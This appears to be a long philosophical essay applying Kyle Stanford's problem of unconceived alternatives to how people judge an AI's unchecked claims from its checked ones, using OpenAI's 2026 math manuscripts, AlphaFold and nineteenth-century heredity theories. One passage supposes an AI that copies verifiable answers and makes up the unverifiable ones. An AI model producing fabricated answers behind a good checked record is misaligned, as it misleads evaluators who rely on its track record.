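# Unconceived alternatives and the limits of human evaluators' imagination

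## Judging an AI's unchecked claims by its checked ones

In the philosophy of science, an unconceived alternative is a serious theory that fits the available evidence about as well as the accepted one but that nobody has thought of yet. Kyle Stanford argued that past scientists repeatedly missed such theories and that today's scientists probably miss them too, an inference known as the New Induction. People who judge the claims of AI systems face a similar problem. They can test some of a system's claims and have to decide whether to believe the rest. If they believe the rest because the tested claims were correct, they are relying on an explanation of why those claims were correct, and there may be other explanations they haven't thought of.

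Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions. Evaluators, the people who judge whether to believe the answers, can check 900 of them without using the AI, by looking up a measurement, running a program or redoing a calculation. They find that 891, or 99%, are right. Nobody is able, or has the time, to check the other 100. Most people would expect about 99 of those to be right too. Here the AI is the source, the 900 answers are checked claims and the 100 are unchecked claims.

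The evaluators checked the 900 questions they could check, not a random sample of the 1,000. With a random sample, ordinary sampling statistics would justify the inference to the other 100, and nobody would need to know why the AI does well. But the questions that people can check may differ from the others in ways that affect the answers. They may be easier, older, or closer to what is in the textbooks. So the evaluators need a reason to think that whatever made the AI right about the 900 also applies to the 100.

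### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A real case is similar in many ways. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a release of new results from a model that the company had not made public. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, and that it followed an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have a proof written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a mathematical argument, according to the repository's count as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

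Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that this statement expresses the original problem and not an easier one. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, noted four days after the release that nobody had yet done this for the formalized statements. They worried little about the most celebrated result, a bound on where the Riemann zeta function can have zeros, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard library's definition of the function. A Lean proof can also differ from the argument in the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found such a mismatch in an earlier OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but the paper's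 argument remains unchecked.

Few claims have been refuted outright. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, and revised fourteen more. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) points out that the three came from the part of the collection without Lean proofs. Three in 722 is few, but the count depends on how hard people have looked as well as on how many errors there are. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts near his own field, found seven relevant and one verified in Lean, and expects acceptance to take time. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to turn out to be right or repairable and some of the proofs to contain errors,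 possibly serious ones, Infobae reported in late November. Some unchecked results also depend on other unchecked results. As of 10 October, the proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions depended on two other results from the same release, both unconfirmed, according to Leech and colleagues.

Evaluators can infer less about the remainder from the Lean-verified results than they can about the 100 from the 900 answers. Lean rejects flawed proofs, so every verified proof would be sound even if most of the model's proofs were bad. Evaluators would want to know how often an attempt at formalization failed because the proof was wrong, but OpenAI's announcement does not include that number. OpenAI also released only the results that it judged significant enough to publish, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers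 Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland has asked it to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which run into the thousands.

An older record comes closer to a fair sample. In February 2026 OpenAI published its attempts at all ten problems of First Proof, a test of research mathematics set by outside experts. At least five attempts were likely correct, and one in which the company had been confident turned out to be wrong, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported. Models are improving quickly, so the newer one, eight months later, is presumably much better, but the verified results don't support a firmer conclusion.

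Some of these systems are superhuman, meaning that they are better than the evaluators at the question at hand. In this sense a pocket calculator is superhuman at long division, and a system can be superhuman relative to one group of evaluators but not another. In November 2026 five physicists accepted an OpenAI proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four known forces, after checking that the Lean statement matched the problem. Lean, a computer proof checker, allowed them to accept the result even though they said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Nothing like Lean exists for most of the questions people put to an AI, such as whether an economic policy will work. On those questions, an evaluator who knows less than the AI has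 little to go on except the AI's record.

### Inference to the best explanation, and inference by elimination

People who believe a source because of its good record usually reason by inference to the best explanation. They compare the explanations they can think of and accept the one that would, if true, best explain the evidence. Someone who sees a dripping umbrella in the hall, for example, concludes that it is raining. The evaluators in the example see 891 right answers out of 900 and conclude that the AI is reliable in general, meaning it tends to get such questions right whether or not anyone can check them. If so, the 100 unchecked answers are probably right too.

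In eliminative inference, a stricter form of this reasoning, people accept a hypothesis because they have ruled out all the others they considered. Suppose the evaluators write down three possibilities: the AI was lucky, it had seen the answers during training, or it is reliable. If the questions are yes-or-no, a guesser gets about 450 of the 900 right, and 891 is more than 29 standard deviations above that, so the evaluators rule out luck. To test whether the AI had seen the answers, they write new questions after its training has ended. It does just as well on these, which leaves reliability as the only one of the three possibilities they haven't ruled out.

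The argument is valid, but it assumes that one of the three explanations is true. The evaluators' tests address only luck and leaked answers, so they can't show that the list is complete. Inference to the best explanation has a milder form of the same weakness, since the best explanation on a poor list can still be poor. The evaluators could add a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed explanations is true, but they would then have to decide how probable it is.

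### The no-miracles argument for AI

Philosophers of science have argued for decades over a broader inference of this kind. Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe. Their best-known argument, the no-miracles argument, is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. Hilary Putnam stated it in 1975.

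In 2024 three philosophers of science worked out a version for AI systems. They spoke of accurate representation in place of truth, because a neural network does not store sentences that could be true or false. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- If a system represents its target accurately, it is likely to succeed: P(success | accurate) is high.
- If a system does not represent its target accurately, it is unlikely to succeed: P(success | not accurate) is low.
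- So a system that succeeds probably represents its target accurately: P(accurate | success) is high.

Each of these probabilities also takes into account how common success is among AI systems of the relevant sort. This is how the philosophers answer the objection that the premises prove nothing unless we know how common accurate systems are. They claim only that the argument is as good as the original, not that it is sound. Anyone who accepts the no-miracles argument for theories should therefore accept it for AI, and finding the AI version absurd is a reason to doubt both.

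The inference depends heavily on how unlikely inaccurate systems are to succeed. The philosophers illustrate the original argument with numbers that carry over to AI. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 systems succeed, and that accurate systems succeed 90% of the time and inaccurate ones 10% of the time. Then 250 systems must be accurate, of which 225 succeed, and 750 inaccurate, of which 75 succeed, so 75% of the successful systems are accurate. If inaccurate systems instead succeed 20% of the time and the other two figures stay the same, about 143 systems are accurate, about 129 of them succeed, and only 43% of the successful systems are accurate. Nobody has measured how often inaccurate systems succeed, yet raising that figure by ten percentage points makes a successful system more likely to be inaccurate than accurate.

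It is also hard to see how anyone would measure the chance that a system succeeds without being accurate. Unlike "accurate", which describes something fairly definite, "not accurate" covers every other way the system might work. The chance of success is an average over all these ways, weighted by how probable each one is. To say that this average is low, an evaluator needs to survey the ways of succeeding without being accurate and have some reason to think the survey has left out nothing likely.

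The philosophers' own example is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. They ask the reader to imagine that it systematically misrepresents proteins, perhaps by proposing shapes that violate the rules of geometry, and say that it would then be far less likely to do so well. They are surely right, but that kind of inaccuracy would obviously lead to failure. A different system could be accurate about proteins resembling those whose shapes experimenters have determined, and wrong about the kinds that have so far resisted experiment. It would do very well in every comparison with experiment. Nothing suggests that AlphaFold2 is such a system (its designers built in a good deal of biology and geometry), but imagining broken geometry doesn't rule that out, or rule out possibilities that nobody has described. The premise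 that inaccurate systems rarely succeed is a judgement about all the alternatives, including unconceived ones, but people can only make it by looking at those they have thought of.

According to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, scientists mostly take at face value the more than 200 million protein structures that AlphaFold has predicted. The main public database held roughly 170,000 structures in 2020, most of them determined by experiment, so there are over a thousand unchecked claims for every checked one. The paper argues that if a "science guru" had a fine record of predicting discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, that record alone would not make the guru's next prediction scientific knowledge. It nevertheless counts AlphaFold's predictions as knowledge, because it holds that science can possess a principle of protein folding that the system has learned and no human can read. But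 the main evidence that AlphaFold has learned such a principle is again its record of success on the proteins that people could check.

### Rival explanations that undermine the unchecked claims

A rival explanation accounts for the source's success on checked claims by something other than general reliability. Many rivals are harmless to someone who only wants to know whether the 100 answers are true. Suppose the AI copies everything from a reference work that happens to cover all 1,000 questions correctly. The AI is not reliable in general and would fail on question 1,001, but the 100 answers are still right.

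Now suppose that the reference work covers only what people have already worked out. Evaluators can check those same questions, because somebody knows the answers. The AI takes the 900 checked claims from the book and makes up the 100 unchecked ones. This explanation is an undermining rival, meaning one on which the unchecked claims are false or no better than guesses. It predicts the same score on the 900 as general reliability does, so the score cannot favour one explanation over the other. Fresh questions would expose an AI that had memorized an answer key, but not one that can only rework known material.

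The distinction makes the evaluators' task smaller than the realist's. A realist who wants to call a theory true has to worry about every serious rival, while evaluators only have to worry about undermining rivals that are at all likely. The same explanation can be harmless for some claims and undermining for others. For example, the imagined protein system would be right about an unchecked protein of a familiar kind but wrong about a strange one.

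Undermining rivals also arise in real cases. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems from a list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Anyone who believed him had some reason to trust GPT-5's next proof of an open problem. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues the problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he does not know of a solution. He said GPT-5 had found existing research that he had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. Skill at searching the literature fully explains those ten successes, but it doesn't help with a problem that nobody has solved. Bloom could supply this explanation because he knew how he had compiled the list. A reader who didn't know that could have rechecked all ten solutions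 line by line and still not have thought of the explanation.

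## Stanford's argument from the history of science

Philosophers worried about unimagined explanations long before AI existed. In *A System of Logic*, the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill warned against believing a hypothesis merely because it accounts for everything known so far. He wrote that two conflicting hypotheses can sometimes both do that, and that there are probably a thousand more that "our minds are unfitted to conceive" because nothing in our experience resembles them.

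Pierre Duhem, a French physicist of the early twentieth century, raised a similar worry about an experiment on light. On one theory, light is a stream of particles and should travel faster in water than in air. On the rival theory, light is a wave in a medium and should travel faster in air. Léon Foucault found that light travels faster in air. Duhem first objected that this might not refute the particle theory, since physicists had derived its prediction using other assumptions, any of which could be wrong. He added that even if the particle theory is false, light has to be a wave only if there is no third possibility. "[I]s it forbidden to be anything else at all?" he asked. Physicists now use quantum mechanics to describe light as neither a stream of Newton's particles nor a vibration in a medium.

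*Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Kyle Stanford's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes both passages.

### Why temporary rivals are enough

Some later philosophers tried to turn the worry into a proof. They looked for empirical equivalents, which are theories that make the same predictions as the accepted one about every possible observation. Bas van Fraassen's example is that Newton believed the universe as a whole is at rest, but his laws predict the same observations if it is drifting at a constant speed in any direction. André Kukla offered ways to construct an equivalent for any theory, such as keeping all its predictions and adding that the theory is false, or that the world obeys it only while somebody is looking.

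Stanford thinks that such rivals show very little. Kukla's recipes work just as well against the belief that there is a table in the room, so they pose no special problem for science. In his 2001 paper *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, Stanford complained that the recipes exchange a problem about science for "familiar philosophical chestnuts". In Newton's case, a physicist can sensibly decline to say how fast the universe is moving and keep the rest of the theory. Physics and cosmology offer a few better examples, but most philosophers are unwilling to generalize from one highly mathematical field to all others.

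One of Kukla's recipes, however, is less far-fetched for an AI than for nature. Nobody has a reason to think that planets behave differently when unobserved, but the AI that copies from a reference work and makes up the rest is a realistic possibility, and it comes close to fitting the recipe.

Stanford's own argument relies on what the philosopher Larry Sklar called transient underdetermination, in which the evidence now available supports two theories about equally, although later evidence could separate them. The argument therefore doesn't need empirical equivalents. A single case is not a serious problem, because scientists can wait for the later evidence. But anyone deciding today whether to believe a theory has only today's evidence. If some rival nearly always fits the current evidence about as well, and another replaces it whenever scientists rule it out, then there is never a good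 time to believe the theory, even though no single rival lasts.

Stanford concedes that today's best theories are considerably better confirmed than every competitor anyone has produced, so any such rivals must be ones scientists haven't thought of. Philip Kitcher and other realists reply that they will worry about a rival when somebody shows them one. This is a reasonable answer to a person who says only that a rival might exist. Stanford responds by looking at how often scientists have missed rivals in the past, to judge whether such rivals usually exist.

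### The New Induction

Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, and *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* (2022) reconstruct Stanford's argument in much the same way:

1. In many fields, past scientists repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the theories they accepted.
2. So today's scientists in those fields are probably failing in the same way.
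3. Eliminative inference is reliable only if people have considered all the likely alternatives before ruling out all but one.
4. So nobody should believe today's theories in those fields insofar as they rest on eliminative inference.

Stanford supports the opening premise with a list of theories that replaced one another. Physicians blamed disease on an imbalance of humours, then on bad air, then on contagion and finally on germs. Chemists moved from phlogiston to oxygen and then to atoms. Aristotle's mechanics was replaced by Descartes's, then Newton's and then today's. Stanford claims that the evidence available at each stage also strongly supported the later theories, which nobody had yet conceived.

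For eliminative inference to be reliable, scientists must have considered all the "likely, plausible, or reasonable" theories, but not every conceivable one. In everyday life, people often manage this. Magnus gives the example of a murder in a secluded manor with five suspects. If the evidence clears four of them, the fifth did it, because there is good reason to think nobody else was there. But a person who knows nothing about computers can't work out by elimination why theirs has stopped working, since the real cause probably isn't among the causes they can think of. Stanford thinks scientists who study the nature of light or the origin of life are more like the computer owner.

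Stanford restricts the conclusion to what he calls fundamental theories, which cover what matter is made of, the remote history of the earth, the smallest workings of the body and the farthest parts of the universe. The restriction doesn't depend on whether anyone can observe the things in question, and he believes in microbes and extinct animals. But he considers it doubtful that rocks are made of atoms, that there are genes, or that humans and spiders share an ancestor.

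Magnus thinks the list of doubtful claims goes further than the argument allows. It includes, for example, the claim that gravity bends the light of distant stars. But astronomers confirmed during eclipses that the sun's gravity bends light, and the sun is a typical star, so they can extend the result to other stars without arguing by elimination. In Magnus's view, the New Induction has to be applied case by case, and it counts against a theory only if scientists reached that theory by elimination and have no good reason to think they had considered all the alternatives.

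An older argument, the pessimistic induction, holds that present theories are probably false because past successful theories turned out to be false. Realists often answer that today's theories are better tested. Magnus points out that this doesn't answer Stanford, whose induction is about scientists rather than theories. A better-tested theory can still have a rival that nobody has imagined, unless scientists have also become better at imagining rivals.

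The focus on imagination also reduces the evidence available to Stanford. Frost-Arnold, in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, objects that Stanford cannot use discarded theories whose successors scientists had already conceived, or theories that scientists did not reach by elimination. Ptolemy, for instance, considered the idea that the earth rotates and rejected it. Although his astronomy was a successful theory that was wrong on that point, it is a poor example of a failure to think of the alternative.

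### Darwin, Galton and Weismann

A list of discarded theories can't show whether scientists had overlooked the later theories or rejected them. Stanford therefore devotes much of his book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) to three nineteenth-century theorists of heredity. He looks for alternatives that the evidence of the time confirmed well and that were serious enough for a scientific community to accept later. *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Stanford, 2006) states both conditions.

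In 1868, Charles Darwin published his theory of pangenesis, which held that all parts of the body give off tiny particles called gemmules. The gemmules were supposed to collect in the reproductive organs and develop into the corresponding parts of the offspring. Hodge (2010), in *The Darwin of pangenesis*, describes them as microscopic buds, by which Darwin thought all living matter reproduces. In *The Provisional Hypothesis of Pangenesis*, Darwin proposes gemmules to explain how a remote ancestor's trait can suddenly reappear, how the effects of using or not using a limb can pass to a child, how joining the tissues of two plants can produce a hybrid, and how an animal can regrow a limb exactly from the line of amputation.

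According to Stanford, Darwin missed the possibility that parent and child resemble each other because of a common cause. In pangenesis, the parent's body produces the child's traits, so a mother's long fingers give off the gemmules that become her daughter's long fingers. In a common-cause theory, the mother's fingers have no influence on her daughter's. Both develop from hereditary material that runs in the family, just as two prints of a photograph look alike because they come from the same negative.

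Darwin's case would not help Stanford if Darwin had considered the common-cause theory and rejected it. His cousin Francis Galton proposed the theory to him, and Stanford concludes from their exchange that Darwin couldn't grasp what Galton meant. If Darwin had trouble with the idea when it was explained to him, he probably hadn't thought of it himself. However, one Victorian writer on heredity, who had read the same chapter on pangenesis closely, believed that Darwin did see that hereditary material might pass directly from generation to generation and wanted to rule this out by experiment. If so, Darwin rejected something close to the common-cause theory, and his case is weaker evidence for Stanford than it seems.

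Galton had started out as an admirer of pangenesis. At the end of 1869, according to his biographer Pearson (1924), he decided to test it. He assumed that gemmules travel in the blood and transfused blood between rabbits to see whether this changed their offspring. It didn't, and Galton gave up the idea that gemmules circulate. (Duhem would have pointed out that the fault could lie in the assumption about blood.)

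In the 1870s Galton replaced pangenesis with his own theory. He called the hereditary material in a newly fertilized egg the stirp, which he defined as the "sum total of the germs" there, as quoted in Pearson's *Life of Francis Galton*. In his theory, a few of these germs develop into body cells. The others stay latent and can pass to the next generation, which would explain how a trait skips from grandparent to grandchild.

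So Galton had the common-cause idea that Darwin lacked. But he assumed that a hereditary element grows into the adult trait, as a seed grows into a plant, and that its effect doesn't depend on its surroundings. Stanford argues that Galton couldn't conceive of a theory without these two assumptions. Geneticists later dropped both. A gene for eye colour doesn't turn into an eye, and its effect depends on the other genes and on conditions in the cell.

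The German biologist August Weismann also believed that hereditary material, which he called germ-plasm, passes from generation to generation. He cut the tails off five generations of mice and found that their descendants' tails were no shorter, which is evidence against Darwin's view that changes to a parent's body affect its offspring. But he had to explain how one egg can give rise to muscle, nerve and skin. He concluded that the germ-plasm must divide unequally as the embryo grows, so that each cell receives only the part it needs, and that the cell uses up that part when the part becomes active.

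Biologists now think that nearly every cell keeps a full set of genes and that cells differ because different genes are active in them. A cell can use a gene without using it up. Stanford infers from Weismann's arguments that he hadn't thought of anything like this. Weismann treated splitting up the germ-plasm as the only possible way for cells to become different during development. If he had known of another mechanism, he would have needed to give a reason against it. Stanford also finds alternatives that the whole scientific community of the time missed, which partly answers the objection that communities think of more than individuals do.

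These cases show failures of imagination, but it is less clear that they all show failures of eliminative inference. Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, reanalyse the same history and argue that biologists have long been aware of the dangers of inference to the best explanation. This fits Darwin, who published pangenesis as a "provisional hypothesis" and so wasn't claiming that it must be true because he couldn't think of another. Weismann was claiming something close to that, at least about how cells differentiate, so he is probably Stanford's best case.

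### Was the missed theory equally well supported?

The New Induction also requires that the evidence of the time supported the missed theory about as well as the accepted one. Magnus doubts that the missed theory had this much support just because it was compatible with the evidence. His example is Newton's mechanics and Einstein's special relativity in 1785.

According to special relativity, a moving clock runs slow by a factor of 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is its speed and c is the speed of light. In Newton's physics, motion does not slow clocks. The earth moves around the sun at about 30 kilometres a second, or one ten-thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed the factor is about 1.000000005, which nobody in 1785 could have distinguished from 1. Every moving object that physicists had observed by then fitted both theories.

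Magnus denies that the evidence therefore supported both equally. By the standards of 1785, he thinks, relativity would have looked like one of the sceptic's fantasies, and physicists could properly have set it aside. The point is easy to put in terms of probability. If N is Newton's theory, R is relativity and E is the evidence, then

P(N | E) / P(R | E) = [P(E | N) / P(E | R)] × [P(N) / P(R)].

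If both theories predict the evidence equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds do not change. A physicist who would have considered Newton's theory a thousand times as probable as relativity before looking at the evidence should think the same afterwards.

Stanford counts an alternative theory as serious, rather than a fantasy, if an actual scientific community eventually accepts it, as happened with relativity. Magnus replies that this makes seriousness a timeless property of a theory, when it depends on what people know. If we all woke up outside a computer simulation and learned that we had lived in it all our lives, we would rightly accept the simulation theory, but this doesn't mean that we should take it seriously now. If we had to take seriously everything that some possible future could lead us to accept, we would have to take every sceptical fantasy seriously,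 and Stanford agrees that we shouldn't.

A defender of Stanford could answer that a later theory is bound to look odd without the assumptions that later scientists use with it. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* considers the reply that the missed alternative would then be the theory together with its auxiliary assumptions. For relativity, these might include the assumption that no clock of the time was accurate enough to show the effect. The reply also suggests that scientists can fail in a different way, by thinking of the right theory but neglecting it because they haven't thought of the assumptions that would make it plausible.

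This helps in some cases, but the combination can still look contrived if nothing known at the time gives a reason to adopt it, and it is hard to see what reason a physicist in 1785 would have had. The defender also cannot add the evidence that scientists found later, because enough imaginary evidence would make even Descartes's hypothesis of an all-deceiving demon credible.

Heredity is a better example for Stanford than relativity. A scientist of Darwin's time could find a common-cause theory plausible, since Galton did. But it is doubtful that Darwin's evidence supported it as well as it supported pangenesis. Darwin believed that the effects of using a limb pass to the next generation. Pangenesis explains this easily, since a changed limb would give off changed gemmules, while a defender of a common-cause theory has to deny it or explain it away. Biologists later concluded that Darwin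 was wrong about this, so failing to explain it turned out not to be a flaw in the common-cause theory. In 1868, though, someone who accepted Darwin's list of facts had a reason to prefer pangenesis.

### Which missed alternatives count?

Stanford variously requires missed alternatives to be serious, plausible or reasonable. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* calls them relevant alternatives and argues that nobody has defined the term in a way that leaves Stanford's argument as strong as it first looks.

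Suppose an alternative is relevant if it had a real chance of being true, given how the world works. Phlogiston and disease-causing bad air never had such a chance. So in each field on Stanford's list, earlier scientists missed only one relevant theory, the one accepted today. It takes little study of history to know that people hadn't always thought of today's theories. The result is the same if today's scientists decide what was plausible, because they also reject the discarded theories.

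This objection may be less damaging than it looks. If one counts scientists instead of theories, there are still many failures, since Aristotle, Descartes and Newton all failed to think of relativity. But a realist could reply that today's physicists are different because they have found the theory that the others missed. The two sides disagree about whether another one remains to be found.

The last option the paper considers is to count an alternative as relevant if scientists of the time would have found it plausible. This keeps the discarded theories in the sample, but historians would have to work out how scientists would have reacted to theories they had never heard of. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists who share an established framework rarely take a fundamental challenge to it seriously until the framework is in crisis. If he was right, scientists of the time would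 have dismissed many of the theories on Stanford's list. The paper concludes that each case needs detailed historical work, and that even Stanford's chapters on heredity don't do enough of it.

Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, notes that words like "plausible" have borderline cases, and asks how close a possibility has to be before it threatens a belief. Someone judging an AI can partly avoid this problem by assigning an appropriate probability to each undermining rival they have thought of, without first sorting the rivals into serious and frivolous ones.

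### Using theories without believing them

Stanford recommends a kind of instrumentalism. Scientists should go on using fundamental theories to make predictions and to intervene in the world, and they need not survey every alternative first. But they should not believe all of the theories' claims about remote parts of nature. A chemist, for example, can rely on atomic theory to design a new material without believing that the theory's description of matter is even approximately true.

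Van Fraassen gives similar advice, but he holds that accepting a theory requires believing only what it says about observable things. In his view, the best explanation anyone has thought of may be the best of a bad lot. Stanford instead draws the line where people can no longer expect to have thought of all the serious alternatives, so he can believe in microbes, though nobody can see them without a microscope.

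It is unclear what it means to use a theory without believing it. Someone who reasons with atomic theory all day, plans experiments with it and stakes money on its predictions behaves very much like a believer. One early complaint about Stanford's book was that it doesn't explain the difference. Leles Júnior (2025), in *Kyle Stanford's epistemic instrumentalism*, asks whether the position is really a moderate form of realism that accepts selected parts of successful theories. Stanford himself has moved towards the middle. In *Realism, Instrumentalism, Particularism*, he welcomes the way realists and instrumentalists have both become more moderate in response to the historical record, and argues that many people in each camp now share a set of commitments.

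Stanford's advice works well when people use a theory in situations where they have already tested it. Engineers could keep designing bridges with Newton's mechanics after Einstein because bridges don't move at anywhere near the speed of light. People can likewise use an AI on the kinds of questions where they have checked its answers. But the advice doesn't help someone who wants to act on one of the 100 unchecked answers, because they need that answer to be right.

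## Whether the historical argument covers today's science

Stanford's detailed evidence concerns three men who worked on heredity during about 25 years of the nineteenth century, but his conclusion covers most of today's fundamental science. Critics have questioned whether the failures of three people are evidence about a whole community, whether he chose a fair sample, and whether science has changed too much since then for his argument to apply.

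### Individuals and communities

Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith, two early critics of Stanford's book, object that other biologists soon thought of the theories that Darwin, Galton and Weismann had missed. A community with many members and plenty of time can find theories that each member would overlook. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, calls this a powerful objection and points out that it holds even if individual scientists are very bad at thinking of alternatives.

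Suppose each scientist in a field has a 1% chance of ever thinking of a certain rival theory. If ten scientists work independently, the chance that at least one thinks of it is just under 10%. With 1,000 scientists, the chance is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%.

Scientists who learned from the same teachers and textbooks don't think independently. If one of them misses a theory because of an assumption they all share, the others will probably miss it too. Magnus thinks successful science makes this likely. Following Kuhn, he argues that scientists make progress because they share a framework and don't question all of it at once, so stopping to survey every possibility first would be counterproductive.

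Godfrey-Smith agrees that numbers alone are not enough, and says a community also needs suitable incentives and a good flow of information. But Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, cites Kevin Zollman's models, in which scientists who share information faster agree faster but are more likely to settle on the wrong theory.

Stanford's main answer is that today's communities would have to be good enough at finding alternatives to have found nearly all the serious ones, not just better at it than Darwin was. He doubts that they could be, because the range of possible theories seems to him to have no definite limits.

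### Missed theories and remaining theories

Ruhmkorff replies that Stanford hasn't shown that there are any serious alternatives left to find. He separates three claims:

- Individual scientists are unlikely to think of a serious alternative when there is one.
- Today's fundamental theories probably have serious alternatives that nobody has conceived.
- However many alternatives scientists find, there will probably always be more.

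Ruhmkorff grants the claim about individuals for the sake of argument but denies that the other two claims follow from it. People may be bad at thinking of alternative theories, but that doesn't mean there is usually one they have missed.

Stanford therefore needs the historical record to show that serious alternatives are common. He found one in every case he examined, but he examined only theories that scientists later gave up. Ruhmkorff thinks the record suggests scientists are better at comparing theories than at inventing them. If so, they will usually replace a theory with a new one rather than with an old rival they had wrongly rejected. Anyone who looks only at discarded theories will then find an unconceived alternative nearly every time, whether or not today's theories have any.

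A field might have only five plausible theories, which scientists think of one at a time, reaching the true one last. They would discard four theories, each in favour of one that nobody had conceived when they adopted its predecessor. Scientists in a field with 500 plausible theories could have the same history so far, but they would still have hundreds of theories to conceive, while those in the smaller field would have found the truth. Ruhmkorff concludes that we can't tell from Stanford's cases which kind of field we are in. If plausible theories are scarce, past failures even make today's theory more likely to be true, since fewer false alternatives remain.

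A fair sample would include theories that never had a serious unconceived alternative, but neither side can supply them. A realist who counts today's theories as successes assumes the point in dispute, and Stanford can't count them as failures because he can't identify any rivals to them. Ruhmkorff adds that the three theories of heredity are closer to one case than three. They are successive accounts of the same phenomena, so today's biologists were bound to reject at least two of them.

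Stanford could answer that he chose a period of history rather than a list of failed theories, and that he might have found theories in it that biologists still accept. Ruhmkorff responds that Stanford's argument would then depend on how many past theories turned out to be false. This would make it the old pessimistic induction, which Stanford meant to improve on.

The sampling objection is probably the most damaging to the New Induction, although it gives no reason to think that today's theories lack rivals. Sklar and van Fraassen find it obvious that many theories nobody has formulated would fit the evidence. The philosopher Richard Boyd argues that few of these would be plausible, because a plausible theory has to fit the other theories scientists already have good reason to accept. If Boyd is right, replacements should eventually stop, so a long period of stability is some evidence for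 his view, though Newton's mechanics lasted more than two centuries before Einstein replaced it.

### Has science become better at finding alternatives?

The philosopher Michael Devitt argues that scientific methods have improved steadily over recent centuries, helped by new technology, and that this is why present theories are more successful. Muntean (2022), in *Thinning the Jungle of “Unconceived Alternatives”*, quotes him as an example of a realist who thinks science has changed too much for Stanford's induction to work. Ludwig Fahrbach argues similarly, based on how science since 1950 differs from earlier science.

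Most scientific work is recent. Dellsén reports in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the number of physics articles has doubled every 10 to 15 years. Even at the slower rate, about 97% of all physics articles would have appeared since 1950. If biology has grown at a roughly similar rate, Stanford's three cases come from an early period that produced a very small share of its articles.

However, better methods of testing don't by themselves help scientists imagine rival theories. The philosopher Peter Lipton compared the progress of science to natural selection, with bad theories dying out and good ones surviving. Magnus replies that selection can only act on variants that have arisen. The number of articles is also a poor measure of the search for rivals, because scientists can publish thousands of papers applying a theory without anyone trying to replace it.

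Stanford goes further and argues that scientists have become worse at conceiving fundamentally new theories, even though they are better at testing the ones they have. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, most researchers lived on their own money or a patron's and could pursue whatever ideas they liked. Professional scientists, by contrast, depend on their colleagues' opinion of their work. After the Second World War, governments began to fund research through peer-reviewed proposals, so a scientist now often has to persuade a panel of established researchers before starting a project. In large modern laboratories, junior scientists work on the leader's programme, so a leader who pursues an unorthodox idea puts the junior scientists' careers at risk too.

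Some of Stanford's evidence comes from experiments on reviewers. In a 1977 study, referees were more likely to recommend a paper if its results agreed with the theory the referees were presumed to hold. In a 2000 study, reviewers rated invented papers higher when they supported conventional treatments than when they supported unorthodox ones, although the evidence was equally strong.

He also uses figures from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large funder of medical research. Researchers with a PhD were typically 36 when they won their first major NIH grant in 1980, and 42 in 2002. Scientists under 40 received more than half of the competitive awards in 1980 but fewer than 17% in 2003. (A prize connected with the NIH for a "promising young scientist" accepted nominees up to the age of 52.)

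The experiments are the better evidence, because they directly show reviewers favouring familiar ideas. The age figures support Stanford only if younger scientists are more likely to come up with fundamentally new theories, as Kuhn believed. Much of the remaining evidence consists of complaints. Rejected applicants have an obvious reason to complain, but Stanford also quotes people who ran the funding agencies, including an acting director of the NIH who said its system probably discourages transformative research. The criticism was still common when Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, looked for explanations of funders' conservatism.

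None of this compares how many alternatives scientists thought of then and now. Stanford admits that these pressures are hard to weigh against the greater size and diversity of modern scientific communities. His own cases also suggest that freedom from grant panels is not enough to keep scientists from missing alternatives. Darwin, a gentleman amateur, could study whatever he liked, yet he is one of Stanford's main examples of a scientist who missed one.

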